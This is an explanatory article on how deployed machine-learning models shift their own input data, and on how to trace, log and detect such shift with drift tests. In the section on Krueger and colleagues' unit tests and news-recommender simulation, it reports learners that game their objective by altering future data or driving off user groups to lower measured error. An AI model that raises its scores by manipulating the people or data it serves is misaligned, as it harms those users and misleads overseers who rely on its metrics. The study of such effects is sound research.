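# Monitoring deployed machine-learning systems for distribution shift caused by their own outputs

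## How a deployed model changes the data it receives

A machine-learning model usually learns from data collected before it was in use. After deployment, its outputs influence what people and other software do, and some of these effects appear in the new data the model receives. Monitoring for this means detecting such changes, separating them from changes that would have happened anyway, and judging whether they do damage.

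Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) describe a simplified case in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. A search engine trains a classifier to predict whether a result is "newsy", meaning relevant to people who want to read the news. In the historical data, newsy results have a high click-through rate (the share of people shown a result who click on it), so the classifier gives high scores to results with many clicks. The engine then features the high-scoring results. Their position on the page attracts more clicks, which raise their next scores and make them still more prominent. The logs appear to show growing interest in those pages, although the pages have not changed and the public may want no more news than before.

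A feedback loop is a causal path from a system's output to its later inputs, labels or training data. Wager and colleagues point out that engineers cannot hope to list every such path beforehand in large industrial systems, where networks of classifiers feed into each other. Engineers therefore need to monitor even a carefully designed system after deployment.

### What can shift

Distribution shift is a change over time in the probability distribution of a system's inputs, of the outcomes it predicts, or of the relation between them. With x for the input and y for the outcome, the usual kinds differ in which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) moves:

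- Covariate shift: P(x) changes, while P(y|x), the relation of outcome to input, stays the same.
- Label shift: P(y) changes, while P(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms are what they were.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) itself changes.

These definitions largely follow Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They wrote the paper after finding that researchers used the same name for different kinds of shift, and different names for the same kind. They call label shift "prior probability shift", and they reserve "concept shift" for cases where P(x) stays the same. They set aside cases where both P(x) and P(y|x) change, which they considered rarer and too hard to solve at the time.

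Cases that mix covariate shift and concept shift are much harder to set aside when the model causes the shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. The lender starts deciding by footwear, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. The distribution of footwear has changed, and so has the relationship between footwear and repayment. Recommender systems can also cause both kinds of shift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a media outlet's inflammatory content may drive moderate users away, which is covariate shift, while exposure to a fake story can change what a given user believes and later wants to read, which is concept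 shift.

The kind of shift determines what data a monitor needs. A monitor can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but it may need labels to detect concept shift. For example, if every label flipped overnight and the inputs kept their distribution, no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

### Self-caused shift and ordinary drift

None of these definitions mentions a cause. Self-caused shift is distribution shift that the system's own outputs produce, whereas ordinary drift would have occurred without the system. Krueger and colleagues illustrate ordinary drift with a crash-prediction model trained on summer data. In winter the model receives data from snowy roads, regardless of its earlier predictions.

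Researchers also use other names for self-caused shift and shift from other causes. Krueger and colleagues coined "auto-induced distributional shift" for the self-caused kind. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call the two kinds "performative drift" and "intrinsic drift". Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call them "endogenous" and "exogenous" in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes in an environment caused by the policy deployed in it.

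The term "endogenous" can mislead, however, because papers define it differently. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls drift endogenous when the mechanism linking one variable to another changes, and exogenous when the change enters through a variable at the root of the causal graph. Neither term indicates whether a deployed model caused the drift. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) use the same two words in a third way, to distinguish two kinds of self-caused shift, one from people's strategic reactions to a prediction and the other from treatments that an agency assigns because of one.

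### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard mathematical framework for the subject. A prediction is called performative when it influences what it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs the apology.

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of inputs and outcomes that arises when that model is in use. Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the smallest expected loss on one fixed distribution. Here the quantity of interest is the performative risk,

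PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z = (X, Y) drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss. The model now appears twice: it makes the predictions, and it helps to make the data that test them.

Most teams retrain in response to any kind of shift. In the formal version, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, the team fits the best model to the data that the current model produced, deploys it, waits for new data, and repeats. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, but a model can have either property without the other.

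A coin from the same paper shows the difference. The coin carries a visible mark, and for one value of the mark the chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ, while the model's prediction is 0.5 + θ. (The other value is the mirror image.) The number ε measures how strongly the prediction moves the coin. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2:

- Before deployment, the chance of heads is 0.70, and the best prediction is 0.70 (θ = 0.20).
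- After deployment of that prediction, the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.74.

Retraining gives a prediction of 0.74, which moves the coin's probability to 0.748, and after a few more rounds both settle at 0.75. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Expected squared error once deployed |
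|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The first model's squared error was 0.21 in testing and drops to 0.194 at launch, so a dashboard would show an improvement just as the predictions become wrong by four percentage points. An input monitor would detect no change, since the marks appear exactly as before.

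In the last row, the optimal model describes its coin less accurately than the stable model does, but it has lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. They split a model's performative risk into its risk on the current data and the change in risk that comes from moving the data. Switching from the stable coin model to the optimal one raises the risk on the current data by about 0.007, but the resulting change in the data lowers the risk by about 0.011.

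Stable points have been compared to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model that produced them. If retraining no longer changes a model, that is therefore poor evidence that feedback is absent, since the feedback loop may have reached a stable point.

Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in θ produces a sufficiently small change in the data. Without these conditions, it can fail completely. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between the two extremes forever and is wrong each time. A navigation service that sends every driver down whichever road was empty an hour ago would behave in much the same way.

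The distribution map is a useful concept but hard to measure. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, and it leaves out how long people take to react. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that reactions take hours in traffic and possibly years among loan applicants. They also describe a "stateful" version of the theory, in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model. Recording the map from real deployments would reveal D(θ) only for the models actually deployed, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has attempted it. Experiments on performative prediction use simulated maps instead.

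### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating loops

In a self-fulfilling loop, a prediction makes the predicted outcome, or more cases like the current one, more likely, while in a self-defeating loop (many authors write "self-negating") it makes them less likely. Gower-Winter and colleagues state this in terms of inputs: after the model gives a case the prediction that sets off the loop, it becomes more likely to meet similar cases in a self-fulfilling loop and less likely to in a self-defeating one. The prediction sets off the loop whether or not it is correct. For example, a page that the search engine scores as newsy gains clicks even if the score is wrong.

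Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team moves from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. Another model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. After retraining on these records, the mortality model overestimates risk, and the readmission model underestimates it for future patients who might not get the follow-up care.

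One system can contain both loops. When a bank charges high interest to applicants with high predicted risk, it makes them more likely to default. Other applicants rearrange their finances to score well, which weakens the correlations the score relied on. A trial on part of the population may not show which effect will be stronger overall. Rodemann and colleagues derive their guarantees for a worst case in which the training sample confirms the model's predictions and the wider population then responds in ways that make them wrong. The guarantees don't predict that this will happen, but the possibility is a reason to distrust a pilot with unusually good results.

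Self-caused shift can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the crash, so the prediction turns out false. The system has shifted the data, as its designers intended. A team that judged the alert by how often its predicted crashes occurred would wrongly conclude that it was failing.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts must invalidate themselves, because people act on them. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast will come true even after it is published, such as the 0.75 in the coin example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends this result by showing that social events can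 always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. It also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the mortality model could be right about every patient the team gave up on.

### The data that would have arrived without the system

To call a shift self-caused is to compare what happened with what would have happened had the system given a different output, or none. The second term is a counterfactual outcome. Wager and colleagues define feedback as exactly this difference. For a case i at time t,

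feedback = (the model's next prediction for i, given that it published its current one) − (the next prediction for i had the model never published anything).

Logs contain only the first term. The correlation between today's predictions and tomorrow's can't replace the second, because the two are nearly always strongly correlated whether or not one influences the other. Engineers could measure the second term for a while by switching the system off, but they often build a predictor so deeply into other software that nobody knows what the right behaviour would be without it.

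Records from before the launch are not an adequate stand-in, as the coin example shows. Suppose a team logs 70% heads before launch and 74% after. A coin that responds to the prediction, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, would produce these figures. So would a coin that ignores predictions but whose own bias drifted from 0.20 to 0.24 in the same month. More data of the same sort will not distinguish the two coins, because their results differ only when the prediction changes. At θ = 0.25, the first coin moves to 75% heads, while the second stays at 74% if its bias has stopped drifting.

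Real systems usually have both causes at work. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where D(θ) is the response to the model, Pₜ is a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The formula is probably too neat, since it keeps the two influences in separate compartments, and a recession may well alter how borrowers respond to a credit score. It does put the question of cause in a better form, as one of how much rather than of yes or no.

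### Three questions for a monitor

Anyone monitoring such a system must determine whether something has changed, whether the system caused the change, and whether the change is harmful. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Snow changes the crash model's data and reduces its accuracy, but the model doesn't cause that change. The collision alert does change its own data, and the effect is beneficial. Standard drift detectors detect only whether something has changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that these detectors cannot tell performative drift from any other type.

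Teams need separate evidence to show that a shift is harmful. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that the signals teams now collect about their data pipelines mainly raise data-quality alerts, which do not show whether an issue affects the model. Lost accuracy is also only one kind of harm, as the mortality example shows. Fybish and Susnjak report two opposed positions described by the philosopher Khosrowi, one that treats performativity as potentially welcome and one that tries to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that reduce their credibility and the second may throw away real benefits. In practice, whether to welcome or counteract performativity depends on what the system is for. A hospital that deploys a readmission model to prevent readmissions should expect more of its high-risk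 predictions to turn out wrong, and should record that expectation before launch so that staff do not mistake the first month of good results for a fault.

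## Tracing how outputs return as inputs, and what to record

Before choosing a statistical test, a team should diagram the paths by which the system's outputs can affect its later data. The diagram shows which data to monitor and how long to wait for an effect to appear. For example, if a bank's high interest rates are causing defaults, the defaults appear months later in loan outcomes, so a weekly comparison of loan applications will not reveal the effect.

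*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what a decision changes: who the system makes decisions about, what those people are like, which features the system measures, what outcome follows, or which data train the model. The table below uses these classes but splits the training class into selective observation and retraining, because missing outcomes distort an accuracy estimate even if nobody retrains the model.

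| Route | Example | Delay | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases get observed | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan | None | No outcomes for refused applicants |
| People change their features | Applicants open extra credit lines to improve their scores | Until people work out the rule and apply again | Inputs bunch just above the approval threshold and predict less well |
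| Changed outcomes | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Immediate effect, visible once the outcome is known | Similar inputs lead to different outcomes under different decisions |
| Changed beliefs or preferences | Readers move towards the views in the articles they see | Gradual, over repeated exposure | The same person's behaviour drifts after exposure |
| Changed user population | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them | Until people fail to return | Return rates fall in some groups |
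| Retraining on the system's own decisions | A hiring model learns only from people the company hired | Until the next release | Scores jump at a release although the inputs have not changed |

Pagan and colleagues note that changes in outcomes take effect immediately, while changes in the population take effect only later. The other delays and the traces follow from how each route works.

One system can have all of these routes, as lending does, and some are hard to tell apart. A recommender may log how long a user looks at each kind of content, which depends on what it displays, so the logged feature will change even if the user's interests do not. A student may respond to a college's admission rule by becoming better prepared or only by practising for the test. Scores rise either way, and the college can tell which happened only from later results.

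A changed population is easy to miss because the people who leave stop producing records. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested in the recommended item than the other. Users who didn't receive the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. Feedback can also correct errors. In another of their simulations, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, and new clicks gradually removed the bias.

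### The policing loop as an urn

Predictive policing combines selective observation with retraining. The software forecasts crime from past records, the police patrol where the forecast is high, and the crimes they find there become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this loop with an urn model and distinguishes *discovered* crimes, which officers find on patrol, from *reported* crimes, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered crimes depend directly on where officers patrol.

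Suppose one officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime on record, in the colour of its district. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of that colour goes in. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and these are the true crime rates. Patrols in proportion to crime would therefore go to B 52.4% of the time (11/21).

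If B has a share s of the balls, its expected share of the next records is

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)).

| B's share of existing records | B's share of new records | B's share of new records after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

Without the correction, B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its share of all records passes the true figure and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B, with probability 1.

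With rates this close, if each district starts with 100 records and new records arrive in their expected proportions, B's share needs about 14,000 further records to reach 60%. One officer would take more than 300 years to collect them. The more practical problem is that the urn hardly corrects the records it starts with. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the initial numbers of balls. Every split is equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, but if it starts with many, the split stays close to where it began. A department that starts with biased records will therefore probably keep the bias.

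The urn model converges on one district much faster when the districts' crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues tested the model on two districts of Oakland, with 609 and 379 past drug incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new ones a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Adding reported crimes with equal weight reduced the error, but by the paper's formula the share still settles near 60%.

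Their correction drops some discovered crimes before they enter the records, and it drops a larger share from districts the officer was more likely to visit. If the officer goes to B on 90 days out of 100 and to A on 10, the expected discoveries are 9.9 crimes in B and 1.0 in A. The department keeps 10% of B's and 90% of A's, which leaves 0.99 and 0.90. This restores the true ratio of 11 to 10 but discards more than four-fifths of the data. The department could instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the probability of the visit, a standard method in survey statistics. Both methods require a record of that probability.

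The correction also worked, though less neatly, on PredPol, a commercial policing system that Ensign and colleagues ran in simulation without changing its internals. Over 300 one-year runs, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly and did not settle at the right share, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it. All these results assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues say that without this assumption, runaway feedback would still occur, but the correction might not prevent it.

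Later work gives reason to doubt the assumption. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation based on Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crimes. In their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore, predictive policing developed bias through feedback, but so did the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. The predictive system was on average fairer and more accurate over the period, although its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier studies of other cities had found. The urn therefore shows how a feedback loop can run away, but not how large the effect will be in a particular city or whom it will harm.

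### A recommender that improves because its users change

The districts in the urn model have fixed crime rates, whereas a recommender's users can change their interests or leave. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm will exploit such changes to improve its measured performance. They began with a "unit test", a problem so small that the cause of any failure would be clear.

At every step the learner predicts two numbers, without any inputs. Both numbers come from normal distributions centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both.

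Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it adjusts the predictions only to reduce the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 a step earlier now has an easier task, so it scores well and the method copies it. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the test, even though the loss function had not changed.

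The same thing happened in a second unit test, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Training counted only the immediate reward, which favours defecting, yet population-based training often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves. Agents trained with Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without population-based training. This happened only with a specially chosen starting point; otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

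Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Each learner moves through a series of parallel copies of the environment, so another learner benefits if it makes the next step easier. In both unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. With small populations and very short intervals, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the recommender put one article at the top, and the user clicked on an article. The user's loyalty to the service grew in proportion to their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article always grew. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without.

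Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster, and their interests both faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way had caused more shift than ordinary ones of equal accuracy, while below 60% they had caused less. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it made ordinary training worse. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the environment drift apart, so that good behaviour in one is no longer good in another. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase the change in users, but it can't show how much real recommenders change them, because Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation and call the model extremely crude.

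A metric can improve because the users changed. Suppose a recommender has two equally large groups of users and predicts clicks with 80% accuracy in one and 50% in the other, for an overall accuracy of 65%. If the second group leaves, overall accuracy rises to 80%, although the model predicts no one better than before. A team can detect this by reporting accuracy for each group and recalculating the total with the mix of users at launch. This does not help if the users stay and become more predictable, since accuracy then rises within each group too. A team that tries several versions on live users and keeps the most accurate is doing by hand much of what population-based training does, and may likewise select versions that raise accuracy by changing the users.

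### Tracing a shift with a causal system map

The routes show where feedback could enter, but after an alarm the team must work backwards from a shifted variable to its source. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose logs show a sudden fall in page visits by younger users. The site's own marketing campaign may have attracted older shoppers, a competitor may be holding a sale, or a change in the data format may have corrupted the logs. The drift alert would be the same in each case, but the right response might be to wait, retrain the model or repair the pipeline.

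*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing the whole system as a causal graph. Some nodes are data the system computes, such as a customer's predicted risk of leaving. Others are conditions that affect the computation, such as the model version or the age of a table. The rest are facts about the world, such as how active customers really are. An arrow from one node to another means the first helps determine the second.

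Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave, decides whom to contact, and uses another model to rank the promotions it could offer. If the promotion rankings shift, the team traces the cause in up to three steps:

1. On a map of the main subsystems, find the one whose output best explains the shift. If the data feeding the outreach decisions are stable but the decisions have changed, a new contact policy may have sent different customers to the ranking model.
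2. On a detailed map of that subsystem, look for the faulty component. A rise in parsing errors would end the search. If the shift was already present in the first data to enter the pipeline, its source may lie outside.
3. On a map of the environment, look for an outside cause, such as a service outage that made customers less active. If none of the known causes explains the change in activity, the source remains undetermined.

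Each step must divide a shift among several possible sources. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. Leest and colleagues illustrate the division with a method that replaces last week's mechanisms with this week's, one at a time, and measures how much each replacement contributes to the shift. The contribution depends on the order of replacement, so the method averages over all orders, which gives the *Shapley value*.

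Suppose young customers each made 12 visits a week and older ones 6, and half the customers were young, so the average was 9. This week only a quarter are young, and a pipeline fault halves every recorded count, so the average is 3.75. Changing the age mix first lowers the average by 1.5, and the fault then lowers it by another 3.75. In the opposite order, the fault accounts for 4.5 and the age mix for 0.75. Averaging the two orders attributes 4.125 of the lost visits to the fault and 1.125 to the age mix, so the team should repair the pipeline first.

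*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* allows arrows from the system's decisions back to the world, for example from an outreach decision to a customer receiving a promotion. Self-caused shift would enter through these arrows. But this kind of causal graph has no cycles, so to include a feedback loop, a team must draw the variables once per period, with an arrow from this week's promotions to next week's activity. If the team leaves that arrow out, the method can't assign the shift to the promotions, and the search will probably end with the source undetermined.

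*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, presents the maps as a way to avoid needless retraining. This benefit is still unproven, since Leest and colleagues list both controlled experiments and production case studies as future work. The full method also requires tracing individual records through every subsystem, which they call an open problem.

A follow-up, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, shows experimentally that the source of a shift affects how well accuracy can be estimated without new labels. It tested a common method, which reweights old labelled cases to resemble the new inputs. When customers really had become less active, the estimated F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was off by 0.01. When a failed database join had wrongly recorded half of them as inactive, it was off by 0.16. However, the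 follow-up treats everything outside the pipeline as a single mechanism, so it doesn't separate shift caused by the system's own outputs from ordinary drift.

### What to log

Many of these analyses need data that the system must record when it makes its decisions. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which records the context of each decision, the action chosen, the probability of choosing it, and the resulting reward, such as a click. It also stores the model's ID. The schema below adapts this record to monitoring, with a lender as the example.

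| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as they were at the time | Monthly income 3,200; two credit lines | Have the inputs shifted? |
| Output computed | Default risk 18% | Has the model's output shifted? |
| Output shown | "Medium risk", or nothing | What could people have reacted to? |
| Model version | Version 14, trained on data up to March | Did the shift begin with a release, and did earlier decisions affect the training data? |
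| Random assignment and its probability | Score shown to the loan officer; 95% chance | Did the output cause the difference? |
| Action taken | Loan granted at 9% interest | Through which decision did the output have its effect, and whose outcomes are missing? |
| Outcome and its delay | Repaid; known after 14 months | Is the model still accurate, and have enough outcomes arrived to tell? |
| Untouched sample from before launch | 10,000 raw applications with outcomes | What did the data look like before the model could affect them? |

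The log needs separate fields for the output the model computed and the output the user saw, because other software or people often change the output in between. Editors at the news site MSN, which used the Decision Service, sometimes fixed a story in place, overriding the model's choice. According to Agarwal and colleagues, typical systems log only the editors' choice, so any stored probability belongs to an article the reader never saw. The problem persists in online advertising. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that auctions, caching and business rules alter a ranking model's output in ways the logs do not record, and that the probabilities are typically neither logged nor well defined. The paper estimates the value of new ranking models without those probabilities, but its rule is to run a live test instead when a new model would show too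 many ads unlike those in the logs.

The system should record the probability of each assignment, called its propensity, when it makes the decision. On MSN, the system by default chose an article at random 33% of the time and otherwise chose the model's top-ranked article. With ten articles available, the top-ranked article had a 70.3% probability of being chosen and each of the others had 3.3%. An analyst can use these probabilities to weight the clicks and estimate how a different policy would have performed, much as the police department could weight its discovered crimes. The same field identifies a holdout group, for which the team randomly withholds the model's output.

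*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that known probabilities are useful because no hidden factor can influence both the action and the outcome when the designer randomises the actions. The method also assumes that each outcome depends only on the action taken in that case. A feedback loop can violate this assumption, because last month's recommendations may have changed what a user wants today. The probabilities for single decisions therefore correct for which cases the system observed, but they do not show what the users would have been like without the system. To learn that, a team needs assignments that stay the same for as long as the loop takes to take effect.

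Storing the input itself, rather than a reference to it, lets analysts see what the model used. Agarwal and colleagues found that systems often store only a reference to a database entry, which a separate process later updates. Delays can also mislead, because clicks on sensational articles arrive quickly and a system that counts results as they come in will temporarily favour those articles. The Decision Service waits a fixed time before it releases any result, ten minutes in MSN's case, and then counts a missing click as no click. A lender would have to wait months, so it should record when each outcome became known and compare only loans of the same age.

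The pre-launch sample should contain raw records as well as the finished features, and the team should never train on it. The team can then rerun the current pipeline on the old records, and any difference from the stored features must come from a change in the pipeline, not in customer behavior. Running a new model version on the same sample shows how much of a jump in scores comes from the model alone. The team has to set this sample aside before launch, because afterwards it can only collect data unaffected by the system if it withholds the output from some cases.

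## Detecting that inputs or outputs have changed

A lender may wait 14 months to learn whether a borrower repays, so for the first year its monitor must rely mostly on the applications and the model's outputs. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes how such monitors usually work. They summarise recent data, measure how far the summary is from that of the reference data, and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. Early detectors often summarised the model's errors, which the paper calls a major restriction because labels are usually missing at the time of detection.

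### What to watch while labels are late

| Signal | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | Monthly income | Changes in how features occur together |
| Learned representation | The vector a neural network computes from a text before classifying it | Anything the network has learned to ignore |
| Predictions | Share of applicants with a predicted risk above 15% | Different outcomes for the same inputs |
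| Confidence | Probability a classifier gives to its top class | Errors made with high confidence |
| Estimated error | A second model's estimate of how often the first is wrong | Errors that both models make |

Each signal reduces a case to one number or a short list of numbers, which can hide a shift. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, point out that a shift in the scores implies a shift in the raw data as long as the scoring function stays fixed. But the raw data can shift without shifting the scores, as in the coin example, where only the outcomes could have revealed the shift.

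The distribution of predictions is probably the best thing to monitor first. It combines all the features in proportion to their effect on the model, so it isn't affected by changes that would not alter any decision. But a new model version changes the scoring function, so the team must rescore the reference data at every release.

### Five standard detectors

A *two-sample test* calculates the probability, or p-value, of a difference between the reference data and the current data at least as large as the one observed, if both come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures this difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

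The *population stability index* (PSI), common in credit scoring, measures the size of a difference. The analyst divides a variable into bins and compares each bin's share of the reference data, pᵢ, with its share of the current data, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, identifies the index as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) in both directions. Suppose half of a lender's applicants had a credit card before launch and 60% have one now. The index is

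(0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04.

By the usual rule of thumb, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. These cut-offs take no account of how many cases the team has. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) presents a better-founded alternative, which it credits to Yurdakul and Naranjo. With n reference cases, m current cases and r bins, if nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. This turns the index into a two-sample test:

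| Cases in each sample | Change in the split | PSI | Rule of thumb | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50/50 to 60/40 | 0.04 | No substantial change | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 50/50 to 60/40 | 0.04 | No substantial change | 0.000007 |
| 1,000,000 | 50/50 to 50.2/49.8 | 0.000016 | No substantial change | 0.005 |

The shift in the last row is statistically significant, but it means only that two more applicants in a thousand have a credit card, which is unlikely to matter to the lender. With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant, so a team should first decide how large a shift would matter and then check whether its samples are large enough to detect a shift of that size.

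The rule of thumb can also raise false alarms. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single bin can dominate the total and trigger a false alarm. For example, a bin that grows from 0.01% to 2% of cases adds 0.105 by itself. The paper compares the index with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2 but is less sensitive to shifts.

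The other three detectors process cases one at a time. The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM) tracks the model's error rate as labels arrive and stores the lowest rate so far. If the lowest rate was 10% after 900 cases, with a standard error of one percentage point, DDM issues a warning when the current error rate plus its standard error reaches 12%, and declares drift at 13%. DDM can mislead when predictions change outcomes. The collision alert, for example, seems to make more errors the better it works. Causal versions of the CUSUM chart are designed to correct this problem.

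*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors or other numeric values. After new values arrive, it checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If so, it drops the older part.

The *cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations that would look harmless one by one. For a value x with normal mean μ, the chart updates

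S ← max(0, S + x − μ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds the control limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, in units of the standard deviation, a rise of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per case on average, so the alarm comes after about ten cases.

| Detector | What it compares | Needs labels? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Two samples | No | Flags trivial shifts in large samples |
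| PSI | Shares in bins | No | Usual cut-offs ignore sample size |
| DDM | Error rate with its lowest level so far | Yes | Alarms come as late as the labels |
| ADWIN | Older and newer parts of one window | Only if it monitors errors | Discards old data after a change |
| CUSUM | Each value with a fixed mean | Only if it monitors errors | Needs a known mean and a target size of shift |

### The cost of repeated testing

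A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If a team applies it to 30 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Testing one feature every day for a year would produce about 18 false alarms. Correlated features or a shared reference sample make the tests dependent, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but leaves it well above 5%.

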